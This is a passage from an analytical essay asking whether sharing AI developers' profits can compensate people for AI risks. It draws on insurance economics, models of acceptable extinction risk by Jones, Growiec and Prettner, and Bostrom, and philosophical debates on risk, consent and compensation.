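In the table above, the universal share pays more per person as success becomes less likely, because its budget is fixed. A firm that has already promised a set amount would not raise it. Suppose a firm has promised the broker 5.88 in either kind of success, and the chance of disaster rises while the chance of shared success falls by the same amount. Her expected payment then falls, because the firm is less likely to pay.

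Her claim to compensation rises at the same time. By the measure used in the factory example, she is owed her expected loss. She would lose 80 in a disaster (120 minus 40), so her expected loss is 80 times the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Expected value of the promised 5.88 | Expected loss from disaster | Payment in a success that would match the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.29 | 4 | 4.44 |
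| 0.10 | 5.00 | 8 | 9.41 |
| 0.20 | 4.41 | 16 | 21.33 |
| 0.30 | 3.82 | 24 | 36.92 |

The promise is worth more than her expected loss at a 5 percent chance of disaster, but about a sixth of it at 30 percent. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the value of her share by about $59 and raises her expected loss by $800. These amounts depend on measuring her loss against shared success. Measured against what she would have earned in a world without advanced AI, her loss might be smaller, but it would still grow with the risk while the value of her share fell.

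The last column shows how much a firm would have to promise to keep up with a growing risk of disaster. The amount rises quickly because the firm has to make up for more danger with payments it makes less often. A developer that took more risks would therefore owe more but, under the same written promise, expect to pay less. Even with a promised payment of 36.92, the broker would still have only 40 in a disaster.

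### When the index misses the loss

Index insurance for farmers has a similar problem. It pays a farmer according to a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station, instead of her own losses. This saves the insurer the cost of inspecting every field, but the payout may not match her loss, for example if insects eat her crop in a year of perfect rain. The chance of such a mismatch is called basis risk.

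Clarke (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, shows that basis risk changes who should buy insurance. People who fear loss more should buy more ordinary insurance, but the most fearful should buy no index insurance. Their worst outcome is to lose the crop and receive no payout, and having paid the premium makes that outcome worse. When the policy costs more than its average payout, people who don't mind risk have no reason to buy it either, so only people between these extremes may want some.

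The working-paper version, Clarke (2011), uses this to explain why poor farmers so rarely buy weather insurance. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought it, though the great majority named rainfall as their most important risk. Other economists had blamed poor understanding, distrust or lack of cash. Using maize yields and weather readings from 31 subdistricts of a developing country, Clarke calculated that no farmer who disliked risk should buy if the price was more than 1.75 times the average payout. The unsubsidised policies that researchers had priced in India all cost at least that much, so the farmers who refused them may have been right.

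An insurer that goes bankrupt creates the same difficulty. *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk* (Biffis and Millossovich, 2012) reports Doherty and Schlesinger's 1990 result that full insurance is never the best choice if a failing insurer pays nothing. *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987) considers a loss with a 20 percent chance and a policy priced at 1.3 times its expected payout. When the insurer always paid, more cautious buyers wanted more cover, up to 95 percent of the loss at the highest level of caution tested. When the insurer failed to pay one claim in ten, the best level of cover peaked at about 77 percent and then fell as buyers became more cautious.

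They doubted that this would matter much in practice, because it happened only at unrealistic levels of caution and rates of non-payment. The highest rate they tried was 30 percent, which is plausible for windfall sharing. In the worked example, the broker's income drops to 40 in two outcomes, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10. A displaced workers' share pays nothing in the second outcome, the disaster, so she gets nothing in 29 percent of the cases in which she needs it.

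A universal windfall share uses the developer's profit as its index, which is a much worse index than rainfall. An index is useful only if a loss is more likely when it triggers a payout than when it doesn't. Clarke writes this condition as r < p(1 − q), where p is the chance of a loss, q is the chance of a payout and r is the chance of a loss with no payout. Leaving extinction aside, the broker's figures are 0.37 for p, 0.89 for q and 0.11 for r. To meet the condition, r would have to be below about 0.04, so the universal share fails by a wide margin. The broker has lost out in 29 percent of the cases where the payout arrives and in all of the cases where it doesn't.

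In Doherty and Schlesinger's model, the insurer can fail only by not paying a valid claim. The universal share likewise pays nothing in a disaster, but it also pays in shared success, when the broker has lost nothing. Catastrophe cover and the displaced workers' share pass Clarke's test because each pays only when she is badly off. Both still have basis risk, since catastrophe cover doesn't pay for her lost job and the displaced workers' share doesn't pay for a disaster.

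A developer may go bankrupt because of the very event that ruins the broker, whereas a farmer's crop failure doesn't affect the rainfall at the weather station. Biffis and Millossovich count this kind of bankruptcy as a separate harm. A policyholder whose insurer defaults loses her premium as well as her payout, possibly when the rest of her wealth is already low. They note that spreading purchases over many insurers helps unless the same catastrophe hits all of them, in which case government guarantees remain essential.

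Unlike the farmer, who pays for her policy, the broker gets her windfall share free, so it can't make her worst outcome worse. But Clarke's warning applies if she gives something up for it. Suppose she paid 5 in every outcome she survived and received 5.59 in either success, a fair price given the odds. She would have 35 in a disaster instead of 40, and overall she would be slightly worse off than with no share. Taxpayers are in this position if their government funds a windfall share by cutting disaster relief, and so are voters who accept weaker safety rules in exchange for a stake.

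Both older papers suggest refunding the premium as a partial remedy. Schlesinger and Schulenburg found that the usual logic of insurance applies again if the insurer refunds the premium whenever it refuses a claim. Clarke found that even the most cautious farmer would buy full cover if she got her premium back after an uncovered loss. The nearest equivalent for windfall sharing is to keep some of the money outside the developer for use in a disaster. If a tenth of the universal share's budget were used to pay the broker 5 in the disaster, her total gain would rise from 0.063 to 0.069.

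### Insurance against losing from a success

The case against profit as an index assumes that the loss to insure against is a disaster. But people can also lose out when AI succeeds and someone else gets the rewards, and the "insurance-like scheme" of Bostrom and colleagues is meant to cover that loss. They borrow the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues say that with superintelligence, part of this ignorance is real rather than imagined.

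The worked example strongly supports this argument. If one of the two successes occurs, the broker has a 71 percent chance of an income of 120 and a 29 percent chance of 40. Suppose everyone faces the same odds and agrees in advance to pool the gains. Winners pay in 23.5, losers receive 56.5, and everybody ends up with 96.5. Her gain is 0.089, more than she gets from the universal share, the upfront payment or catastrophe cover, and the pool needs no outside money. Her average income stays the same, so the whole benefit comes from moving income to the outcome where she needs it most.

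Profit is a good trigger for this purpose, as it is for a windfall share that goes to displaced workers. The pool pays her nothing in a disaster, which it was not designed to cover.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe how a person might lose out. Income from capital is less evenly spread than income from wages, so replacing workers with machines would tend to concentrate wealth. The builder of the first superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could overcome. Rapid change could also make some fortunes and wipe out others. They claim only that extreme versions of these outcomes are more likely than in ordinary times.

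The veil may be only partly real, since Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places are less likely than others to produce superintelligence. Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan has only a 5 percent chance of an income of 120 if AI succeeds, and otherwise has 40. Insurance priced on her own odds would then give her 44. The pool gives her 96.5 only if people with better odds agree to ignore their advantage. That may be fair, but the agreement then rests on fairness, and an investor in San Francisco has much less self-interested reason to sign it.

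They add in a footnote that someone who starts poor could gain if AI reshuffled everyone's position at random, because the poorest would on average move up. In that case, the people who are now rich would most want protection. The girl's interest in a pool therefore depends on whether AI reshuffles the existing order or reinforces it.

She could also lose control over her own life, and a windfall payment does little for someone in that position. Bostrom and colleagues say most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none, so they want a scheme that also keeps power widely spread.

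### AI shares as a hedge for workers

People could in principle get some of this insurance themselves by buying shares in AI firms. If AI replaces them, their wages fall but their shares rise. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could get enough insurance this way. Many of the important firms are private, some keep their work secret, and most of the rise in a new kind of asset's price may be over by the time its success is obvious.

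Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, builds this idea into a model of share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline, the tests and the preface, and AI agents wrote nearly all the rest. He reports that the agents made minor mathematical errors and that one proposition is wrong as it stands.

The model's "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the world richer and the typical household poorer. In the main version, total consumption rises by 50 percent but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI firms' share of all public dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, and their dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier level. Because these dividends grow when the household is poorer, AI shares act as insurance, and households bid up their price. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent and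 there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

So a household has to pay heavily for the protection, and a worker with no savings can't buy it at all. That is a reason to give the public shares instead of advising people to buy them. In the broker's example, a public fund of AI shares might pay her 4.17 in shared success and 10 when AI takes her job, for the same expected cost of 5. She would gain 0.076, compared with 0.063 if the payments were equal in both outcomes.

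AI shares become a weaker hedge as bad outcomes become more likely. If one singularity in five killed everyone, the price of AI shares in Chen's model would drop from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, because the outcomes in which they pay would be less likely. The model doesn't include disasters that people survive. If such a disaster bankrupted AI firms and shut down the broker's line of work, she would lose both her shares and her livelihood, and owning the shares would have increased her exposure to AI instead of reducing it.

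Much of the AI wealth in Chen's model belongs to founders and early investors whose shares the household cannot buy. Chen argues that a cautious household might therefore choose to block AI, even when a good result is more than twice as likely as a bad one, but that it would not do so if it could trade every share. The claim about trading every share fails. Chen says it holds only without any risk of extinction, but the paper's numerical example includes a 5 percent risk. The model also assigns extinction a value of zero and every possible life a negative value, so extinction counts as the best result. The argument may still be right about people who fear only for their income, but it doesn't show whether access to shares would make anyone willing to accept a risk to their life.

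Taxes and transfers could compensate households where the share market can't. In the larger singularity in Chen's model, output grows tenfold and the household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted. In the smaller singularity, the same tax and waste would leave it only about 5 percent better off than before. If output grows tenfold, even a badly run scheme can work, provided the government can still tax the owners.

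*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes paying households more directly, through a "sovereign AI dividend fund" that would hold a public claim on the returns from AI infrastructure. It also proposes a tax on AI computing to support displaced workers, and longer and more generous unemployment insurance. The tax could raise money from a developer that makes no profit, and the insurance would pay people who lose their jobs whatever happens to the firm that automated their work. Together, the tax and insurance would cover some of the losses that payments tied to profit would miss, but a disaster that shut down the data centres would end the tax revenue just as unemployment claims rose.

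## Whether payments to survivors can offset a risk of death

The comparison of payments for the broker in Izmir counted only outcomes she survives. Some of the outcomes people fear most from AI would kill her, and she could not then receive a windfall share. Two older results in economics suggest that the share could still compensate for a risk of death, at least for someone who thinks only of herself.

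### Insuring what money cannot replace

In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) studied losses that money cannot reverse. Suppose the broker owns two violins, and insurance costs no more than its average payout. She could replace one for $500, so she should insure it for that amount, and a fire would then leave her no worse off. The other belonged to her grandfather. She would pay $20,000 to get it back after a fire, but she could not buy it anywhere.

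Cook and Graham's analysis implies that she usually shouldn't insure her grandfather's violin for $20,000. Insurance is worth buying when it moves money to an outcome where an extra dollar is more useful. Losing the violin would grieve her, but it wouldn't make her short of cash. If an extra dollar is exactly as useful to her after the fire as before, she should buy no insurance at all. More generally, people who value such a possession more as they grow richer should insure it for less than it is worth to them, even though losing it will then leave them worse off.

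A person with nobody to provide for gets no benefit from money paid after her death, so she should gladly trade a payment due at her death for a larger one while she is alive.

An annuity pays only while the buyer lives, so buyers give up money if they die in exchange for more if they survive. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, showed that someone with no wish to leave money behind should put all her savings into annuities if the price is fair. Suppose 1,000 people aged 70 each put $10,000 into a pool for a year, at no interest, and 30 of them die. The 970 survivors divide $10 million and get about $10,309 each. If none of the 1,000 wanted to leave money behind, joining was a better choice for each of them than saving alone, because each gave up only money she could not have used.

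The same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose a developer's work carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and the developer can spend an average of $1,000 per person. It could give everyone $1,000 now or promise everyone $1,111 if humanity survives. Someone who would save the $1,000 should prefer the promise. For that person, it isn't a defect that a windfall share pays nothing after extinction.

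This defence doesn't cover disasters that some people survive, and even for extinction it is incomplete. A person who would spend the $1,000 straight away may prefer to have it now, since she can enjoy it before the danger arrives. Many people also want to leave money to others, and Yaari found that such people should buy life insurance as well as annuities. Extinction leaves no heirs, so this matters only when a disaster kills some people and spares others. If the broker dies and her daughter lives, the daughter loses her mother's income as well as her mother, and a scheme that pays only survivors would give her at most her own share.

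The developer's incentives are also unchanged. The broker may not mind missing a payment she would not have lived to spend, but a fixed promise to pay survivors still costs the developer less as the risk of death grows.

### The largest risk a share can offset

How large a payment would make up for a given risk of death? Set the value of being dead at zero, and write u(now) for the value of a year of life at a person's present level of consumption. Without AI she has u(now). With AI she has a chance p of dying, and otherwise a richer life worth u(with share). She comes out ahead as long as

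(1 − p) × u(with share) ≥ u(now),

and rearranging gives the largest risk she should accept:

p = 1 − u(now) ÷ u(with share).

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers several possibilities. In one, the value of a year of life is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is yearly consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000. Jones chose the 7 to match what people seem to pay for safety. Economists commonly put the value of a life in the United States at around $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption. The 7 gives an average American's year, where c = 1, a value of 6.

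The table compares this curve with logarithmic utility, the assumption behind the broker's example, adjusted so that a year is again worth 6 today.

| Consumption with the share | Value of a year, 7 − 1/c | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by a tenth | 6.09 | 1.5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Up by half | 6.33 | 5.3 percent | 6.3 percent |
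| Doubled | 6.50 | 7.7 percent | 10.4 percent |
| 10 times | 6.90 | 13.0 percent | 27.7 percent |
| 55 times | 6.98 | 14.1 percent | 40.0 percent |
| Unlimited | 7.00 | 14.3 percent | 100 percent |

On the first curve, doubling someone's income offsets a 7.7 percent risk of death, and unlimited money offsets only 14.3 percent. A year of life is already worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, so extra money adds little once a person is comfortable. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. The two curves give similar values for small gains but very different values for enormous ones, which nobody has ever experienced.

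Actual windfall-sharing proposals are near the bottom of this scale. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the $49 a year in O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example offsets about a 0.02 percent risk of death, or one chance in 4,900.

The same sum offsets more risk for a poorer person. An extra $20,000 a year would make up for a 16.7 percent risk of death to someone living on $20,000, but only a 1.5 percent risk to someone living on $80,000. Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. His curve can't be used to estimate how much more willing, because it breaks down at low incomes. It assigns a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that the many people living on less would be better off dead, though they plainly don't think so.

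Longer life can offset far more risk than money can. The value of a person's remaining life can be calculated by multiplying the value of a year by the number of years she expects to have left. If AI doubled her income, the largest acceptable risk would be 7.7 percent. If it also raised her remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, that limit would rise to 38.5 percent. The 20 extra years alone would offset a risk of 33.3 percent. Money can raise the value of each year from 6 towards 7, while each added year brings another 6. By this calculation, unlimited wealth is worth about as much as six years and eight months of extra life.

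Access to life-extending treatment might matter far more to people at risk of death than a share of profits would. The cash would help with that risk mainly if it paid for treatment they couldn't otherwise get.

### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Jones applies his curves to a society that can choose how many years to use powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual American rate of growth, and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Because a year of life is worth six years' consumption, that 1 percent chance is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so in this model society should use the AI.

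As people get richer, though, they have more to lose. The value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much as at the start and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. Society would choose this much risk if it could stop at the best moment. It would accept up to 40 percent for a 55-fold gain offered all at once, as in the table.

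With the curve 7 − 1/c, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If extra money loses its usefulness even faster, the accumulated risk when society stops is 2 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost starts at 12 percent of consumption, which already exceeds the gain, so society should never use the AI, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up" and that his aim is to show which economic forces matter. Doubling the assumed yearly risk reduces his 33 percent to zero, so that figure is a poor guide to how much danger anyone should accept.

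Longer life changes his results the same way it changes the formula. Jones (2025) reports in slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI also cut death rates in half. Someone who thinks only of her own survival has no reason to care whether cancer or AI kills her, so she should look at her total chance of dying.

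Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world in which the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year forever with one in which AI makes it grow much faster but may kill everyone at the outset. If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and each future year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the largest acceptable risk that everyone dies is about 45 percent under logarithmic utility and about one in 100,000 under a utility curve of the same type as 7 − 1/c. They consider the second case the realistic one and conclude that society would often do better not to build such AI.

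The difference between one in 100,000 and Jones's 4 percent comes mostly from how far today's consumption is above the minimum at which life has no value in each model. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so they already have more than 99.99 percent of the well-being that consumption could ever give them. In Jones's model, the average American consumes seven times the minimum.

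The figure of 47,000 also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using Jones's value and changing nothing else raises the largest acceptable risk from one in 100,000 to about 8 percent, so the lower figure shouldn't carry much weight. The more general finding, that cautious people accept much less risk than logarithmic utility suggests, still holds.

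Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the danger. Even under logarithmic utility, which makes people most willing to gamble, they would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They would also accept a 45 percent risk if the only alternative were a world without the AI. These results are consistent because someone can prefer a dangerous opportunity to none and still want most of the gains spent on making it safer.

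Jones reaches a similar view with a more cautious curve. In his simulations, the best level of spending to reduce the risk averages about 8 percent of national income, even though he gives no weight to future generations. In about a third of the simulations, the best level is zero, either because the risk is tiny or because spending would do little to reduce it.

### Longer life and the 97 percent figure

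Bostrom, who argued with colleagues that the girl in Azerbaijan is owed a share, has since made a different argument based on longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which would give a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, then on these figures launching it at once raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means whenever p is below about 97 percent.

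This is the same formula with years of life in place of income. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if those years were also twice as good.

Bostrom compares the decision to develop AI to that of a patient who will die of heart disease unless she has surgery that may itself kill her. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette as less apt. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that anyone who counts the risks of AI has to count those deaths too.

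The 97 percent limit depends on valuing a year 1,000 years from now as highly as next year. If each future year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the limit falls to about 44 percent. Bostrom also doubts that people value extra years equally. He expects few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. In the simplest version of his model, which counts only life expectancy, that flip is an even bargain without the money, so by his own account most people are more cautious than the model implies.

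His later versions allow for this caution and for the possibility of waiting. If the risk is 50 percent today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, launching immediately is better than never launching, but the best choice in the version based on life expectancy is to wait 9.4 years. A risk is acceptable under the formula if taking it is better than never having superintelligence, but taking it may still be worse than waiting ten years for the same technology.

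People would also disagree about when to launch. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with ten years left should accept a risk of death of up to 66.7 percent, while one with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should.

He acknowledges much of what the paper omits. It considers only people alive now, not future generations, and does not by itself support any particular policy. He has also said that the simple model shows the point at which life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

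A 97 percent chance that everybody dies, with a 3 percent chance that everybody lives longer, gives the same average life expectancy as a policy certain to kill 97 percent of people and extend the lives of the rest. Almost nobody would accept that policy, so equal averages can't be enough to justify the gamble. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the policy would treat people far more unequally. Both points are reasonable, but they rest on moral considerations that the average leaves out.

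Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more broadly that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that the paper's standpoint is only part of a plausible moral view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One critic answered that even politicians who don't weigh future people equally would be horrified at the prospect of humanity ending, which seems right.

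The formula can include such concern. Suppose the broker regards extinction as twice as bad as her own death alone. With the curve 7 − 1/c, the risk that a doubled income offsets falls from 7.7 percent to 4 percent, and the risk that unlimited money offsets falls from 14.3 percent to 7.7 percent. In Bostrom's comparison, the limit would fall only from 97 to about 94 percent, because 1,400 years of life is such a large benefit. Someone who cared about humanity's survival much more than her own would need a different calculation.

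Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the calculation resembles what people want. He guesses that most people would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He has no survey to support this guess, but it fits poorly with all of the limits above. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a developer would be deciding for everybody, which raises a moral question separate from how much risk the gains could offset.

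### A typical person and an actual one

In all these models, the person who bears the risk also receives the gains. Jones models a single typical person whose consumption grows as fast as the economy, as do Growiec and Prettner. Bostrom assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life. Their results don't apply to somebody who bears the risk and receives nothing. For her, a year of life is worth the same with AI as without it, so the largest acceptable risk is zero.

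Suppose AI success would double the income of two people in three and halve that of the third. Average income would rise by half, and a person who was sure to receive that average could accept a 5.3 percent risk of death. But a person who doesn't know which group she will be in has a two-in-three chance of a life worth 6.5 a year and a one-in-three chance of one worth 5. The average is 6, the same as now, so she has no reason to accept any risk of death. If the winners shared enough of their gains to give everyone the average income, she could accept 5.3 percent.

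This is the best argument for windfall sharing against a risk of death, but it works only if the money is paid. None of the calculations shows that a developer has promised such a share or would honour the promise. They also don't show that everyone would accept the risk in return for the share, because the highest risk a person would accept depends on their age, income, caution and concern for others. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few leaders of AI companies could decide for everyone, and that these leaders' past success in business suggests they are less cautious than most people.

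## Whether a share of the gains counts as compensation

A share of AI's gains might be large enough that the broker in Izmir would have accepted the risk in return for it. But nobody made her that offer, and there is a case against calling the payment compensation at all:

1. Someone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their consent owes them compensation.
2. Compensation has to make up for the claimant's loss.
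3. A windfall share pays out only in outcomes where that loss has not occurred.
4. So a windfall share does not compensate people for the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle is a cautious version of the first premise, so people who defend windfall sharing because of AI's risks can hardly reject that premise. They have to dispute the second or third.

A smaller case makes the premises easier to test. A factory owner wants to run a new chemical process beside a town of 1,000 people. The plant has a one-in-50 chance of exploding during its working life. An explosion would ruin the owner and injure 100 of the neighbours, costing each victim $400,000 in care and lost earnings. Each neighbour therefore has a one-in-500 chance of injury and an expected loss of $800. The owner won't cover injuries, but he offers each neighbour a share of the profits that will be worth $1,000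 if the plant runs safely throughout its working life.

| What the owner provides | Neighbour who stays unhurt | Neighbour injured in an explosion | Average cost per neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit share | $1,000 if there is no explosion, otherwise nothing | Nothing | $980 |
| Cover for injuries | Nothing | $400,000 | $800 |
| Upfront payment | $800 | $800 | $800 |

The shares cost the owner more on average than cover would, yet they never reach anyone who gets hurt.

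### Losses that come with success

Suppose the plant makes glass bottles, and 20 of the neighbours make bottles by hand. If the plant runs safely, these neighbours lose their customers but also receive their profit shares, so the claim that the shares pay out only when no loss has occurred is false for them. The same is true of workers whom AI replaces. A payment of $1,000 is little to someone who has lost her living, but a payment can be too small and still count as compensation.

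For displaced workers, the difficulty is in the argument's opening premise. The owner outsold the bottle-makers rather than endangering them, and people don't normally owe damages to competitors they beat. A displaced worker can reply that AI, unlike most ordinary competition, might remove whole occupations at once and leave her nowhere to go. That is a good reason to help her, but it rests on her need and on a fair division of wealth, and it would be just as good if AI had never put anyone in danger. A windfall share may suit displaced workers well, but the argument from risk gives them little claim to it.

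### Whether exposure is itself a loss

Whether the other neighbours have lost anything depends on whether the loss is the injury or the exposure to risk. If it is the injury, they have lost nothing when the plant runs safely, and their $1,000 makes up for nothing. If it is the exposure, they have all been losing something since the day the plant opened, so the share does go to people who have lost something. The claim that the share pays only where no loss has occurred is then false for everyone, though a share would still fail people in an explosion, who were injured as well as exposed.

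Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being exposed to a risk is itself a loss. She says people have an interest in not being in danger as well as an interest in not getting hurt, so someone who puts them in danger damages the first interest even if no injury follows. Perry disagrees in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). He argues that a probability describes either how little somebody knows or how often injuries happen in a group of similar people, and that a risk in either sense doesn't make a particular person worse off. If a valve almost fails one night while a neighbour is asleep, and she never hears about it, Finkelstein would say that she was worse off that night, while Perry would say that she was not.

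Exposure to a risk often has effects that both of them could count as losses. The neighbours may lie awake, their houses may lose value, and they may spend money on alarms. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gives the example of someone who learns that his arm may be broken, and that he will get $500 more than full compensation if it is. He may still be afraid, because people fear a broken arm whatever they think of the injury and the payment together. A payment that arrives after ten safe years could compensate people for living with that fear.

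The girl in Azerbaijan has never heard of AI, so it has caused her no fear, and if it turns out well, it won't have injured her either. If Perry is right, she would then have no claim to compensation for the risk, even though that is the outcome in which she would receive a share of the windfall. The argument that she deserves a share as compensation depends on Finkelstein's view, or something close to it.

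Many people would struggle to say firmly whether the sleeping neighbour lost anything, and a scheme to pay everyone in the world for their exposure to AI's risks would depend on the answer.

### Paying the exposed or paying the injured

Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than she would have been if someone else had not acted. He admits to ignoring hard questions about this comparison. For instance, a plant's owner could say that his plant has made nobody worse off if a rival would otherwise have built the same plant across the river. Each AI developer could make the same argument about its rivals, and if the argument were accepted for all of them, none would owe compensation.

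Nozick lists three possible rules for a risky action. A society could forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. It could allow the action as long as the person responsible pays those who are actually injured, or as long as he pays everyone exposed to the risk. He finds paying everyone exposed plausible if imposing a risk already violates a person's rights, perhaps because it frightens her.

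He points out that people who are all paid for a risk can pool the money and compensate whoever is injured. In the town, this would work if the injuries were separate accidents. There would be about two, costing $800,000, and 1,000 payments of $800 would cover them. But an explosion would injure 100 people at once and cost $40 million, and the pool would cover only 2 percent of that. The neighbours would have to spend the $800,000 on insurance from a company with customers elsewhere. After a disaster that struck most of the world, there might be no such company.

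The neighbours can't pool their profit shares to pay the injured, because the shares pay out only when nobody has been injured. But they could sell the shares beforehand, for at most $980 each. If an insurer sold cover at its average cost, a neighbour could then buy it for $800 and keep up to $180 whatever happened. Assume that her savings and future earnings come to $500,000 and that equal percentage changes in that sum matter equally to her, as in the broker's example. If she couldn't sell her $1,000 share, living beside the plant with it would be as bad for her as losing about $630 for certain.

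Nozick describes a similar sale for risks of death, in which a living person sells her estate's right to payment to a company that buys many such rights. He also suggests that if nothing can really compensate for death, the next best thing may be to pay everyone who runs the risk. This suggestion is his strongest support for paying people for exposure, and it applies most of all to extinction.

Nozick is less help to an owner who says he can't afford cover. Many people impose risks they could never pay for, and Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" He thinks people who stop an epileptic from driving should compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage, because nearly everyone drives. But residents who stop a factory from using an unusually dangerous process owe the manufacturer nothing for his lost profit, at least if he has another way to earn a living.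 So the owner in the example is offering profit shares in return for something the neighbours are entitled to refuse.

### Posner's lottery ticket

The law-and-economics scholar Richard Posner went further than Nozick. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980), he defended the view that courts should favour whatever rules make society richest. He argued that many of the people who lose under those rules have no complaint because their earlier chance of gain has already compensated them. In his view, someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody cheated or forced her. The same is true of a business that fails because a competitor makes a better product, since profits in a risky trade include extra for the chance of failure.

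By this reasoning, a neighbour who bought her house cheaply because everyone expected a chemical plant next door has already been compensated, but a family that has lived there for 60 years got no discount. The broker and the girl in Azerbaijan never made such a purchase either.

Katz (1990), in *The Assumption of Risk Argument*, starts from the same lottery, whose loser is sorry but wouldn't dream of complaining. Katz asks why people feel entitled to complain in other cases where they took a risk and lost.

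Coleman answered Posner in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), arguing that accepting a risk is different from consenting to the loss. A tenant who takes a cheap flat in a dangerous street hasn't agreed to be burgled, and she can still demand her television back from the burglar. The lottery loser has no complaint because the draw was fair and she chose to enter it.

Posner also argued that when nobody was asked, the most efficient rules still have people's consent, because rational people would have agreed to them. Coleman replied, as Craswell (1992) recounts, that the appeal to consent adds nothing if the only reason to think people would have agreed is that the rule is efficient. Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, similarly objected that a rule can be in someone's interest beforehand without her having accepted it. In an earlier essay, *The Original Position* (1973),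 he imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a neighbour who would have accepted $1,000 before engineers found a crack in the reactor can't be forced to accept that sum afterwards.

These replies refute Posner's claim that the losers consented, but the losers may still have been compensated, because compensation doesn't require consent. Damages compensate an injured pedestrian even though she never agreed to the accident. Similarly, a chance of a payout might compensate the broker for the risk, if it was worth enough to her at the time, but it wouldn't give the developer permission to impose that risk.

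### Money in place of safety

Even a large enough sum may be the wrong kind of compensation. Goodin (1989), in *Theories of Compensation*, distinguishes between giving people the means to pursue the same ends as before and giving them something else that leaves them equally satisfied overall. If the explosion costs a carpenter his hand, the owner could pay for a prosthesis and an adapted workshop, so that he can keep working as a carpenter. Or the owner could pay for a long holiday that leaves the carpenter just as satisfied overall. Goodin thinks the second kind of compensation is inferior, and a particularly poor excuse for causing the loss on purpose.

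The neighbours lose their safety when the plant opens. Blast walls, a paid move to another town or insurance would partly replace it. A profit share that pays for a new kitchen serves a different purpose, and so does a windfall share for someone whose life AI has put at risk. A share of the gains comes closer to replacing what a worker loses when AI takes their job, because the money replaces their wages and pays for the same food and rent, although it doesn't replace the work.

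People can sensibly give up one thing they value for another. The miner who spends his hazard pay on his daughter's schooling has done this, and nobody should tell him that he chose badly. But he made that choice for himself, whereas the owner is making it for the whole town.

### Fair exchange, prospects and results

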